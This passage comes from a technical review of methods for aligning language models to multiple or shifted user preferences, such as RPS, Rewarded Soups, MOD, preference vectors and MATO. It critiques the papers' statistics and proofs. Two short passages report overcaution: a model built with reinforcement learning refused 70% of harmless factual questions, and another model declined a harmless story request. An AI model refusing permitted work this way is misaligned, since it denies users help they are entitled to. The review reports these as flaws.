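| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| DPO, summarization | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| RRHF, summarization | 70.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 | 72.0 |
| LIRE, summarization | 82.5 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

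Worst-case training alone gained at most 1 point in three rows and lost 8 to 17 points in the other three. Adding calibration turned most of those losses into gains, which supports the concern that a few bad examples can dominate worst-case training.

The method requires developers to know roughly where each response came from. It did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, where the preferred responses come from several sources, and Zhu and colleagues expect little benefit on clean data. It also protects only the preferences behind the trusted responses. If a minority's favourite responses look different from the trusted ones, calibration lowers their weight, whereas group-robust training would raise it.

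### Matching the method to the expected shift

| Method | Shift it prepares for | What developers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler DPO | The same comparisons in other proportions | A temperature |
| Wasserstein DPO | Slightly different prompts and responses | A radius |
| DPO-PRO | Different odds of each choice on the same pairs | Estimates of those odds |
| Group-robust preference optimization | Other proportions of known groups | A group label for each comparison |
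| TPO | Other group proportions, similar prompts and some reversed choices | Group labels or clusters, and three radii |
| Calibration-based reweighting | A dataset that mixes trusted responses with others | The source of each response |

Every method except basic group-robust optimization also needs a setting for the size of the shift. Jian and Yang chose TPO's radii by accuracy on validation data with the same mixture as the training data, so they did not account for how far users might move from that mixture. They found that moderate values of the radius for choices helped and that large ones lowered accuracy. A developer with even a few hundred comparisons from new users could use those to choose the radius instead, and keep a separate set to measure the remaining gap.

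## Sampling from nearby preferences at inference time

Developers who build on a released model may lack both the training data and the compute to retrain it, and some of their users may want trade-offs outside its training range. Mao and colleagues presented Robust Preference Selection (RPS) for this situation at ICLR 2026. RPS leaves the model unchanged, generates responses under several trade-offs close to the user's, and keeps the response that suits the user best.

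### The procedure

The user's preference direction is the target. RPS has three steps:

1. Choose five directions within 30° of the target.
2. Have the model write one response for each of them, with that direction in the prompt.
3. Score the five responses with the reward model, calculate each one's weighted score at the target, and return the highest.

Suppose a summarizer was trained on angles down to −45° and wrongly writes the medium summary at any angle beyond that. A user asks for −60°, and the five sampled directions are −80°, −70°, −55°, −45° and −35°. The first three prompts produce the medium summary, which scores −10.0 at −60°, and the other two produce the short one, which scores 6.5. RPS returns the short summary. Five attempts at −60° would all have produced the medium one. The one-line summary would score 13.1, but RPS can't return it because none of the five prompts produces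 it.

The baseline in the experiments draws five responses at the target and picks the best in the same way. Both methods therefore generate and score the same number of responses, and only the directions in the prompts differ. Mao and colleagues call the last step "consensus selection", but it involves no voting. The method is ordinary best-of-N sampling, except that the candidates come from prompts with nearby preference directions.

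The written algorithm for RPS generates candidate directions and keeps the five closest to the target, but the experiments are described as sampling five directions from the neighbourhood. This difference matters for reproducing the method. If the code generated 100 random candidates and kept the closest five, all five would usually lie within about 1.5° of the target, and RPS would hardly differ from the baseline.

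### Results by angle and by judge

The experiments cover three 7-billion-parameter models: the Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) model, the DPO-trained Zephyr-7B-Beta, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the supervised model. The prompts come from UltraFeedback (2,000), HelpSteer (503) and HelpSteer2 (518). The eight targets run from +10° to +45°, all outside the DPA model's training arc of −45° to 0°.

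GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods' responses, shown in random order. Its prompt included the weights on helpfulness and verbosity, a rule that false or unsafe responses should lose regardless of length, and the option to declare a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged the same comparisons with the same prompt, in three passes. The table shows how often RPS won, in percent, for three of the nine model-dataset pairs.

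| Target | DPA model, UltraFeedback, GPT-4o-mini | Same, Claude | DPO model, HelpSteer2, GPT-4o-mini | Same, Claude | Supervised model, HelpSteer2, GPT-4o-mini | Same, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 55.1 | 53.4 | 53.0 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| 15° | 56.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 52.4 |
| 20° | 53.4 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| 25° | 58.1 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 62.1 | 51.2 |
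| 30° | 59.3 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 66.7 | 54.7 |
| 35° | 61.2 | 52.4 | 54.1 | 58.2 | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| 40° | 64.9 | 55.0 | 54.2 | 63.5 | 83.2 | 69.4 |
| 45° | 69.1 | 57.6 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 94.3 | 83.5 |

For the DPA model on UltraFeedback, the win rate with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rises with the angle from 55.1% to 69.1%, which is the source of the "up to 69%" in the paper's abstract. With Claude as the judge, it goes from 53.4% to 57.6%, with a dip in between. On HelpSteer, the DPA model's win rate rises steadily from 56.1% to 64.3% with GPT-4o-mini, but with Claude it is 58.6% at 35° and then drops to 51.5% and 52.2% at the last two angles. Mao and colleagues write that the second judge's results closely track the first's. This is fair for the averages, which are above 50% for every model and dataset under both judges, but not for the rise with the angle, which is their main evidence that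 RPS repairs a transfer gap.

The DPO model gains little. On UltraFeedback, its win rate under GPT-4o-mini stays between 51.5% and 52.8%, with a margin of error of about ±2 points for 2,000 prompts. On HelpSteer2, which has 518 prompts, the margin is about ±4 points. The win rate under Claude rises to 63.5% at 40° there and falls back to 51.5% at 45°. That swing is too large to be due to the choice of prompts, and the method gives no reason to expect it.

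The supervised model has both the largest and some of the smallest gains. At 45° it wins 94.3% of comparisons on HelpSteer2, 59.8% on HelpSteer and 52.4% on UltraFeedback. The model, direction and method are the same in all three cases, so something about the HelpSteer2 requests or the responses to them must matter more than the angle. The first step in finding out what would be to read the baseline's responses on HelpSteer2.

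### Human raters and the length of responses

Mao and colleagues also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare responses on HelpSteer2 at two angles, with a majority vote of three workers per pair:

| Model and target | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA model, 20° | 57.8 | 53.0 | 50.6 |
| DPA model, 45° | 68.8 | 60.9 | 72.1 |
| DPO model, 20° | 53.6 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
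| DPO model, 45° | 54.5 | 51.5 | 50.4 |
| Supervised model, 20° | 58.9 | 53.4 | 55.6 |
| Supervised model, 45° | 94.3 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

The human results make it unlikely that the gains at 45° are a quirk of one judge. However, the raters saw no difference for the DPA model at 20° or for the DPO model at 45°.

The raters were also told to judge verbosity by how appropriate the length is, "not unnecessarily long or repetitive", whereas a positive weight on the reward model's verbosity score favours length itself. At one cent per comparison, a worker who spent a minute on each pair would have earned 60 cents an hour, which gave raters little incentive to read two long responses carefully.

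A judge's preference for longer responses could explain part of the disagreement between the two models. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, GPT-4o-mini had the strongest such preference of any judge relative to human annotators, at 11.3 points. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded responses with filler and found that most judges preferred the longer version, while Claude Sonnet 4, the predecessor of the judge used here, slightly preferred the concise one. However, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, with GPT-4o-mini's the largest at 0.010, although the study used only one rubric and one measure of length.

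At +45° the user has asked for length, so a judge that rewards it is partly right to do so. But a judge that overrates length would inflate RPS's win rate if RPS's responses are longer. They may well be, because the neighbourhood of +45° extends to +75°, where verbosity gets nearly all the weight. In one published example, the user asked for synonyms of "beautiful". The baseline gave ten words and a remark on context, and RPS won with a numbered list of 50. Word counts for the stored responses would show how typical this example is.

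### Averages and ablations

The supervised model's average win rate on HelpSteer2 is 65.4% in the summary table, 67.3% in the text, and 68.0% when calculated from the eight per-angle figures. Seven of the nine averages in the summary table are 0.4 to 2.6 points lower than those calculated from the per-angle figures, and the other two match. These discrepancies don't change which method wins, but the tables evidently come from different calculations.

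The 67.3% also appears in the ablations, which varied the number of directions and the radius on HelpSteer2. Win rates are again in percent, under GPT-4o-mini:

| Model | 3 directions, 30° | 4 directions, 30° | 5 directions, 30° | 5 directions, 20° | 5 directions, 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 54.3 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| DPO | 49.4 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| Supervised | 56.4 | 56.2 | 67.3 | 55.7 | 55.9 |

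Mao and colleagues conclude that RPS is robust to its settings, but the table suggests the opposite for two of the models. The supervised model's win rate is 11 points higher at 30°, the setting used in the main experiments, than at the other settings, where it is about 56%. The DPO model's win rate is at or below 50% at every setting other than 30°. The researchers chose 30° in preliminary pilots. If those pilots used the same prompts as the final test, some of the advantage at 30° comes from choosing the setting that did well on those prompts.

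The ablations average over directions 3 to 10, but the paper defines only eight directions, ending at +45°. If the figures by angle are right and the ablation reused them, the supervised model must have averaged about 51% on directions 9 and 10, down from 94.3% at 45°. Either the advantage almost disappears just beyond the published range, or the two sets of numbers come from different runs.

### What the theorem assumes

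Under two assumptions, Mao and colleagues prove that the best of the neighbouring responses has a higher expected score at the target than the best of the baseline responses. Here v is the target, vᵢ is a neighbouring direction, Y and Yᵢ are the responses written for v and vᵢ, and r(Y) denotes the scores of Y.

- **Better neighbours:** vᵢ · r(Yᵢ) tends to be higher than v · r(Y). Each response counts in the direction for which the model wrote it.
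- **Local consistency:** turning the direction from vᵢ to v changes a response's weighted score by at most a constant L times the angle between them.

The conclusion, however, is about v · r(Yᵢ), the neighbour's response scored at the target, and the assumptions don't imply it. Suppose that the target is 45° and the neighbour is 15°:

| Response | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Score at 15° | Score at 45° |
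|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, written for 45° | 80 | 10 | 79.9 | 63.6 |
| Neighbour, written for 15° | 78 | 8 | 77.4 | 60.8 |

The assumption of better neighbours holds because the neighbour's response scores 77.4 in its own direction, while the target's response scores 63.6 in the target direction. Local consistency also holds, because the neighbour's response loses 16.6 points when the direction turns by 30°, and the limit is 74 points with the constant that Mao and colleagues suggest, the length of the longest possible reward vector. Yet the neighbour's response is worse on both objectives, and in the target direction it scores 2.8 points less than the target's response.

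Weighted scores in different directions aren't comparable. The same baseline response scores 79.9 at 15° and 63.6 at 45°, so it passes the test against itself. A model that ignored the direction could therefore satisfy both assumptions. RPS would then draw its candidates from the same distribution as the baseline and gain nothing, contrary to the theorem.

The formal version of the theorem requires every neighbour to be better. This assumption fails on the far side of the target, where the baseline's response at 75° scores only 30.4. A neighbourhood centred on the target has as many directions beyond it as before it.

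The proof can be repaired by requiring that, for every threshold t, each neighbour's response is at least as likely as the baseline's to score above t under the target preference. The best of five responses scores t or less only if all five do, and the probability of this is the product of their individual probabilities of scoring t or less. If none of those probabilities is larger than the baseline's, their product is no larger than the baseline's product.

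The neighbours only have to match the baseline on average, because the product of five probabilities is never larger than their average raised to the fifth power. Suppose there are two candidates, and each baseline response has a 50% chance of scoring t or less. Both score t or less 25% of the time. If one neighbour's chance is 20% and the other's is 80%, the average is still 50%, but both score t or less only 16% of the time. Two prompts that differ in quality can therefore beat one prompt used twice, even when neither the model nor its training makes the neighbouring prompts better on average.

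Mao and colleagues support local consistency with the score correlations described earlier, but these cover rotations of at most 10°, and the neighbouring preferences can be 30° away. A high correlation would also not be enough to establish local consistency, because it stays high if every response loses the same 16 points.

### Why the method might work

Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to neighbouring directions lying closer to the training range, where the model is better. For the DPA model, this fits the small angles best. Around +10°, the neighbourhood runs from −20° to +40°, so a third of it lies inside the training arc. Around +20° the share is a sixth, and around +30° the neighbourhood only touches the edge. At 35°, 40° and 45°, no neighbour reaches the arc, and at 45° the closest is still 15° outside, yet these angles have the largest gains under GPT-4o-mini. The explanation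 could still hold if the model gets steadily worse with distance from the arc, so that it does better at +20° than at +45° despite being trained on neither. But then the half of the neighbourhood beyond the target should be worse than the target.

The DPO and supervised models never trained on stated directions, so they have no better-trained region to sample from. The largest gain in the study, the supervised model's 94.3%, therefore needs another explanation. Mao and colleagues suggest that RPS acts as guidance for a model that treats the weights as instructions. That may be right, but the theorem describes a different mechanism.

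The simplest alternative explanation is variety. Five different prompts may give more varied candidates than one prompt used five times, and best-of-N selection benefits from variety whether or not a preference is off-distribution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this for tasks with checkable answers in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. They prove that varying the prompt lowers the failure rate of best-of-N sampling if the chance of success differs between prompts and no prompt is much worse than the original. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of programming problems. It solved 82.1% of the problems with the plain prompt, 89.9% when the prompts included varied problem-solving strategies, and 81.6% when they included lines of a nonsense poem.

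Prompts also helped most at a medium distance from the question. Repeating the question word for word or adding unrelated ideas had no effect. RPS likewise worked best at a middle radius, 30° rather than 20° or 40°, so the ablation fits this explanation as well as it fits Mao and colleagues'.

Variety can help even when training used exactly the weights that the test uses. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find routes through mazes, with separate scores for reaching the exit, collecting two kinds of item and avoiding lava. One version trained directly on the average of the four scores. Another wrote three routes at a time and earned the score of the best route under each of several random weightings. The test took the best of several routes by the plain average:

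| Model | Best of 3 | Best of 5 | Best of 30 | Spread of the routes' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.714 | 0.905 |
| Trained on the average | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.003 |
| Trained on random weightings, three routes at a time | 0.512 | 0.564 | 0.593 | 1.006 |

The model trained on the average wrote nearly the same route every time, so extra attempts didn't help. The untrained model's typical route was much worse, but the best of its 30 attempts beat both trained models. With enough attempts, a model whose outputs are worse on average but more varied can produce the best result.

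### The measurement that would decide

A win rate compares only the winners of each pool, so it can't show why one pool's winner is better. The decisive figures are the average and the spread of all the candidates' weighted scores at the target. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which gives these invented cases:

| Pool of candidates | Average at the target | Standard deviation | Expected best of five |
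|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 3 | 63.5 |
| Neighbours from a better-trained region | 62 | 3 | 65.5 |
| Neighbours that are only more varied | 60 | 5 | 65.8 |
| Neighbours that are worse but more varied | 59 | 5 | 64.8 |

All three kinds of neighbour beat the baseline by similar amounts. Only the two middle columns distinguish them. If the neighbours' average is higher, the model responds better to nearby directions. If the average is the same or lower and the spread is wider, RPS is a way to get varied candidates, and other kinds of variation might work as well.

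The measurement requires no new responses, because both methods already score every candidate. It does require the correct output of the reward model, and as noted earlier, Mao and colleagues appear to have mistaken the overall quality score for the verbosity score. If so, the averages at "+45°" describe the wrong trade-off and need to be recalculated, but the comparison between the methods is still fair because both selected responses by the same score.

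A few further checks would make the result clearer. One is to sample five responses at the target and reword the instruction each time, which would add variety without changing the direction. Another is to compare neighbours that are closer to the training arc than the target is with those that are farther away. If the explanation based on training is right, only the closer ones should be better. There is also no control at a trained direction, such as −20°, so we don't know whether RPS wins 55% of the time there too.

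### What the method costs

RPS takes as long as the baseline but about five times as long as generating a single response. In Mao and colleagues' measurements, the supervised model wrote 1,000 responses in 4.67 hours, or 16.8 seconds each, so a user would wait 84 seconds for five responses written one after another. Generating them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The user also can't read the response as it is being written, because the reward model has to score complete responses before RPS can choose one.

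The measured times for RPS and the baseline, in hours, are identical to four decimal places. Two separate runs would almost never match this closely if response lengths varied naturally, so the test probably used a fixed length. In practice, the neighbouring preferences may produce longer responses than the target, and RPS would then take longer.

A service that scores responses as it writes them needs more memory than the 14.7 GB reported for both methods. That figure is about what the language model's weights alone occupy in the usual 16-bit format. The reward model is also built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, so it needs roughly as much again.

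Retraining takes less compute than sampling extra responses only if enough requests fall outside the training range. Wang and colleagues put each round of DPA training at about 60 GPU hours, or 240 hours for four rounds. The four extra responses per request take about 67 seconds, so roughly 13,000 requests would take 240 hours. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different hardware, and serving many requests together would greatly reduce the compute per response.

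### When to use it

RPS suits a service that gets few off-distribution requests, can tolerate some delay, and has a reward model that someone has checked at the target directions. The check matters most because picking the top-scoring response already favours responses the reward model scores too highly, and RPS's wider range of candidates may include more unusual responses with inflated scores.

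Before adopting RPS, a developer should try prompting with the nearest trained direction, as in the diagnostic test described earlier. If that direction reliably scores better at the target, using it for every such request takes one response instead of five. For the DPA model at +45°, the nearest trained direction is 0°, which lies outside the 30° radius, so RPS never tries it. The selection step scores every candidate at the target, whatever prompt produced it, so the directions don't have to be close. Adding 0° to the five would require one more response and might produce the best one.

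Sampling from nearby preferences won't help if a model's responses don't depend on the weights in its prompt. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accidentally trained such a model in the maze task, where it scored 0.205 whether the prompt contained the target weights or random ones. Sampling also won't help if the objectives hardly conflict, because nearby weights then don't lead to different trade-offs. On UltraFeedback, with five objectives that nearly agreed, the training method that scored best in the mazes did no better than ordinary training.

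If RPS helps and the requests are common, a developer can train the model on the responses that RPS selects. Directional Preference Alignment already trains on the best of several responses for each direction, so the responses selected at +30° or +45° can go into another round of that training, with the target direction in the prompt. After that, one response per request may be enough.

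## Combining separately trained models to reach new preferences

Robust Preference Selection varies the preference direction in one model's prompt. Developers can also reach an untrained mixture by training a separate component model for each objective and combining the components when a request arrives. The components take no preference direction as input, so they can't follow one incorrectly. But the combined model is never scored on the requested mixture during training, so its quality there depends on the combining rule.

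### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start every component from the same fine-tuned model and train each one on a single reward model with reinforcement learning. They then average the components' parameters in the proportions the user wants:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_kθ_k

Here θ_i denotes the parameters of the component for objective i, and the weights are never negative and sum to one. The result is one ordinary model that runs at normal speed. The developer can set the coefficients to the user's weights, or try several sets of coefficients on validation prompts and keep the best.

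A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of models that give the same output can produce a model that gives a different one. Suppose a model has two parameters and outputs their product. The parameters (4, 1) and (1, 4) both give 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25. If the models are closer together, at (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1), both give 3.99 and their average gives 4. Rame and colleagues rely on the shared starting point to keep the models close. They note that averaging fails for models trained from scratch, and their proof that it is nearly optimal covers only a simplified setting with quadratic rewards.

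The first working hypothesis is that a merged model scores at least the weighted average of its components' scores on every objective. Suppose the helpfulness component scores 80 for helpfulness and 30 for brevity, and the brevity component scores 50 for helpfulness and 70 for brevity. An equal merge should then score at least 65 for helpfulness and 50 for brevity. A lower score on either would show that the averaging has failed.

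That is a low bar, because a service could reach 65 and 50 on average by sending half of its requests to each component. A user with the direction (0.5, 0.5) would do better with the brevity component alone, whose weighted score is 60, than with the merge, which scores 57.5. Merging helps this user only if the merged model scores above 60. That requires the second hypothesis, that the merged models trace the Pareto front.

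Rame and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarized texts, using one scorer for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared the merged models with models trained separately for individual mixtures of the two scores. They measured hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, it was 0.367 for the merged models and 0.340 for the separately trained ones. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 and 1.186. Merging the models from two training runs therefore came close to matching a separate training run for each mixture.

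These objectives may have been easy to combine. In the same paper's conversational assistant tests, all the scorers judged whether an answer was adequate, so they probably conflicted little. On BeaverTails, where harmlessness and helpfulness conflict more, Rewarded Soups had a clearly smaller hypervolume than MAESTRO in the comparison described earlier.

### Mixing the next-token probabilities

In an image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues found that averaging two models' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, at twice the computation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, build on a similar idea. Their method, Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD), runs all the components on the same text and combines their probabilities for the next token:

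p(token) ∝ p₁(token)^w₁ × p₂(token)^w₂ × …

The sign ∝ means that the products are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a user wants 0.7 helpfulness and 0.3 brevity, and the summary of *Romeo and Juliet* is one sentence long. With invented probabilities, and only three possible continuations, the next step looks like this:

| Next token | Helpfulness model | Brevity model | Product at 0.7 and 0.3 | Mixed probability |
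|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 60% | 15% | 0.396 | 52% |
| "Juliet" | 30% | 5% | 0.175 | 23% |
| End of response | 10% | 80% | 0.187 | 25% |

For "The", the product is 0.60^0.7 × 0.15^0.3 = 0.699 × 0.566 = 0.396. The three products add up to 0.758, which gives "The" a probability of 0.396 / 0.758 = 52%. The method draws a token from the last column, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The chance of stopping here is 25%, compared with 10% for the helpfulness model alone.

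The product rule follows from the formula behind DPO, in which an ideal component gives a response with reward r a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(r/β). If two ideal components have rewards r₁ and r₂, raising each one's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives a value proportional to the starting model's probability times exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β), because the weights sum to one. This is the ideal model for the weighted reward, so ideal components could be combined for any weighting without further training.

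The rule holds only if the components share a starting model, a vocabulary and a drift penalty β. If the brevity component was trained with half the penalty, its weight of 0.3 has the effect of 0.6. The rule applies to complete responses, so using it one token at a time is an approximation. Suppose two models each start half of their responses with "Two" and half with "In". After "Two" they agree completely, but after "In" one model chooses the first of two endings nine times in ten and the other chooses the second nine times in ten. At equal weights, mixing whole responses produces "Two" 62.5% of the time, because the models agree on what follows it, while mixing token by token produces it 50% of the time.

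Shi and colleagues acknowledge that token-level decoding may lower quality and that their analysis mostly leaves out approximation errors. Any resulting loss of quality should appear at the middle mixtures, since the method runs only one component at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If quality also fell short at both extremes, that would suggest the components were poorly trained.

### Components trained on skewed mixtures

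Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, also average parameters, but they train each component on a combination of rewards. With two objectives, the mixtures might be (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so both components have already learned to balance the objectives. The merging coefficients then have to allow for the skew. One way is to choose them so that the components' training mixtures average to the requested one. For a helpfulness weight w, the first coefficient is (w − 0.3) / 0.4 and the second is one minus the first:

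| Requested helpfulness weight | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |

Above 0.7, the merged model extrapolates beyond the first component, away from the second. By this rule, 6 of the 11 mixtures that Lee and colleagues tested required extrapolation, yet Bone Soups had a larger hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on all the BeaverTails pairs in the earlier table. This is indirect evidence that moderate extrapolation can work.

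The amount of skew matters because components with similar training mixtures need larger coefficients. With mixtures of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), a request for helpfulness alone would need coefficients of 3 and −2. Lee and colleagues found the method sensitive to the amount of skew. Xie and colleagues report that on Reddit summaries the method clearly beat Rewarded Soups and MOD but had a smaller hypervolume than Rewards-in-Context, which followed the requested weights poorly and had only six points on its front.

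### Pushing beyond the trained extremes

Bone Soups extrapolates in the parameters to serve ordinary weights between 0 and 1. The theatregoer's direction, (0.8, −0.6), also has a negative weight. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, propose a method that allows this. They train one DPO model on pairs ranked by helpfulness and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, which makes it unhelpful. The difference between the two models' parameters is the preference vector:

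φ_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

They build a harmlessness vector in the same way and add both to the starting model:

θ = θ_base + η_helpful × φ_helpful + η_harmless × φ_harmless

The coefficients η can be negative or larger than one. If helpful and unhelpful training changed the parameters in exactly opposite ways, η = 0.5 would reproduce the helpful model and η = −0.5 the unhelpful one. The default, η = 1, would give a model twice as far from the starting model as either of them. The two changes are only roughly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.71 for the helpfulness models built on Llama-3.1-8B, so these values are approximate, but the default still extrapolates beyond the trained models.

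Liang and colleagues varied both coefficients from −1 to 1 on that model, and the helpfulness and harmlessness scores changed smoothly in the intended directions. A finer grid from 0.5 to 1.5 showed mild trade-offs between the two. When both coefficients were raised together, the scores peaked near 1, and accuracy on commonsense questions held up within a reasonable range. They suggest negative coefficients for qualities such as verbosity, but tested negative coefficients only on helpfulness and harmlessness.

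These results show that the coefficients control the scores, but they don't measure a transfer gap. Measuring one would require a reference model trained for the same trade-off and a way to convert a direction such as (0.8, −0.6) into coefficients. Liang and colleagues describe choosing the coefficients as an open problem.

It is also unclear how much the reversed models contribute. On Llama-3.1-8B, the helpful and harmless changes alone gave a harmlessness score of 1.27, while the full vectors gave 3.25. But subtracting the reversed model's change also makes the step longer. If both helpfulness changes are equally long, the full vector is about 1.85 times as long as either one. Scaling up the helpful and harmless changes by that factor would show whether the reversed models add anything besides length.

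Extrapolation can cause problems that helpfulness and harmlessness scores don't reveal. A version built with reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score from 2.0 to 2.5 and its harmlessness score from 3.3 to 5.9. It would have ranked first on those two scores alone, but it refused 70% of harmless factual questions, compared with 10% for the DPO version and 19% for Rewarded Soups. Its vectors also varied widely between training runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 for helpfulness, while the DPO vectors were almost identical.

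MOD's formula also accepts negative weights. With weights of 1.3 on the helpfulness model and −0.3 on the brevity model, the chance of ending the response in the earlier example falls to about 4%, from 10% under the helpfulness model alone. However, negative weights amplify tokens to which the subtracted model gives almost no probability. A stray token with a probability of 0.1% under the helpfulness model and one in a million under the brevity model would rise to about 0.5%, which could spoil a response a few hundred tokens long. Luo and colleagues and *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) tested MOD only with weights between 0 and 1.

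### Changing the weights during a response

All of these methods keep the coefficients fixed for the whole response. Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), the method of Son and colleagues, recalculates them as the response grows and doesn't ask the user for any weights. It uses one unchanged language model and trains a value function for each objective, which is a model that predicts the finished response's score from the text so far. At each step it solves

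max over π, min over w, of λ × Σ w_g V_g(π) − KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the distribution over the next block of tokens, V_g is the predicted score for objective g, and the last term penalizes drifting from the original model. The minimization looks for the weights under which the best available continuation is worst. For given weights, the best π has a closed form, so only a small convex problem over the weights remains.

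RMOD samples 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, predicts their scores, updates the weights a few times and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted prediction. For example, if two candidates have predicted helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (9, 2) and (5, 5), the first scores higher with equal weights, 5.5 to 5. The worst case puts all the weight on harmlessness, so RMOD keeps the second.

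Son and colleagues tested RMOD on HH-RLHF with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. RMOD's score on its weaker objective was higher than the equivalent score for Rewarded Soups and MOD, each run at six weightings. This comparison is a fair test of balance, but not of how well those two methods follow stated weights, since a user who asks for helpfulness alone accepts a low harmlessness score. With GPT-4o as the judge, the lower of RMOD's two ratings was higher than the original model's lower rating on 59.1% of prompts, compared with 57.6% for the same decoding with equal weights. If the judge rated all 1,024 test prompts, the margin of error is about ±3 points, so the difference may be due to chance. In another test with up to ten objectives, RMOD's lowest score stayed above that of equal weighting, though both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

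The theatregoer can't tell RMOD to favour brevity. MATO, the method of Luo and colleagues, starts from the user's weights u and adjusts them during the response. Its components are a single model with different instructions, one for each objective. For every token, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with an objective's instruction and without it serves as a stand-in reward. If S_k is the total for objective k so far, the new weight is

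w_k ∝ u_k × exp(−S_k / τ)

so objectives that the response has neglected gain weight. MATO then mixes the probabilities as MOD does, multiplies in those from a prompt that lists all the objectives with the user's weights, and applies 80 small updates that push the result further from the plain model.

The setting τ determines how strongly the method overrides the user's weights. At τ = 1, which Luo and colleagues used, a user with weights 0.7 and 0.3 and totals of 2 and 1 gets new weights of 0.46 and 0.54. The second objective now counts for more than the first, although the user wanted it to count for less than half as much.

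### An untested explanation for weaker trained models

Luo and colleagues compared MATO with three methods that need training: MOD, Rewards-in-Context, and reinforcement learning with a separate model for each mixture of objectives. They used Qwen3-8B with the helpfulness and humour objectives on HH-RLHF, and tested six mixtures from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in steps of 0.2. The trained methods had smooth, evenly spread fronts but generally scored lower than methods without training, which Luo and colleagues describe as "likely due to train-test distribution shift".

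No experiment tested this explanation, and the design allows little such shift. Training used HH-RLHF's training prompts and testing used its test prompts, with the same two reward models for both. The reinforcement learning method trained a separate model for each mixture, so no mixture was new to it either. Scoring the trained models on their own training prompts would settle the question, because a shift can't explain the gap if they also trail on those prompts.

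Poor training is at least as plausible an explanation for the lower scores. When asked for a story about nuclear physics, with weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for humour, the reinforcement learning model repeatedly replied that it wasn't sure it should. Luo and colleagues also say that trained models are more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward models, but that would normally raise their scores.

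### Adding an objective that no component was trained on

The simplest way to add an objective is to train another component. For image captions, Rame and colleagues averaged five models, each trained on a different text-overlap metric, and each added model widened the range of metrics on which the merged model did well. Merged models also outperformed the individual components on metrics that no component had been trained on, and the best merging coefficients depended on which training metric the new metric resembled.

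Liang and colleagues added vectors for psychological counselling and for honesty to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same two plus counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same two plus honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
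| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors, every score was above the starting model's, but helpfulness and harmlessness were each about a quarter lower than with two. The counselling vector alone pushed honesty below its starting level. Measured interference between the vectors rose from 0.41 with two to 2.33 with four. A developer who adds an objective therefore has to retest the old ones.

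MATO needs only a written description of the new objective. The requests in Luo and colleagues' test, described earlier, cover 107 preferences. On Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o gave MATO an average rating of 4.30, compared with 4.19 for simply listing the preferences in the prompt. The lowest ratings averaged 3.42 for MATO and 3.23 for listing the preferences. In a separate test that varied the number of preferences, MATO had a clear advantage only with six or more.

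This depends on the model understanding the description. The stand-in rewards matched the judges' ordering of the objectives in 66% to 72% of cases, and Luo and colleagues did not compare these rewards with human ratings. Lee and colleagues' conditioned model also adapted to a new pair of objectives when given a changed prompt, so combination methods are not the only ones that can add objectives described in words.

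### What each method costs

| Method | What the developer keeps | Model passes per token | What a new objective requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | One model per objective | 1 | One training run |
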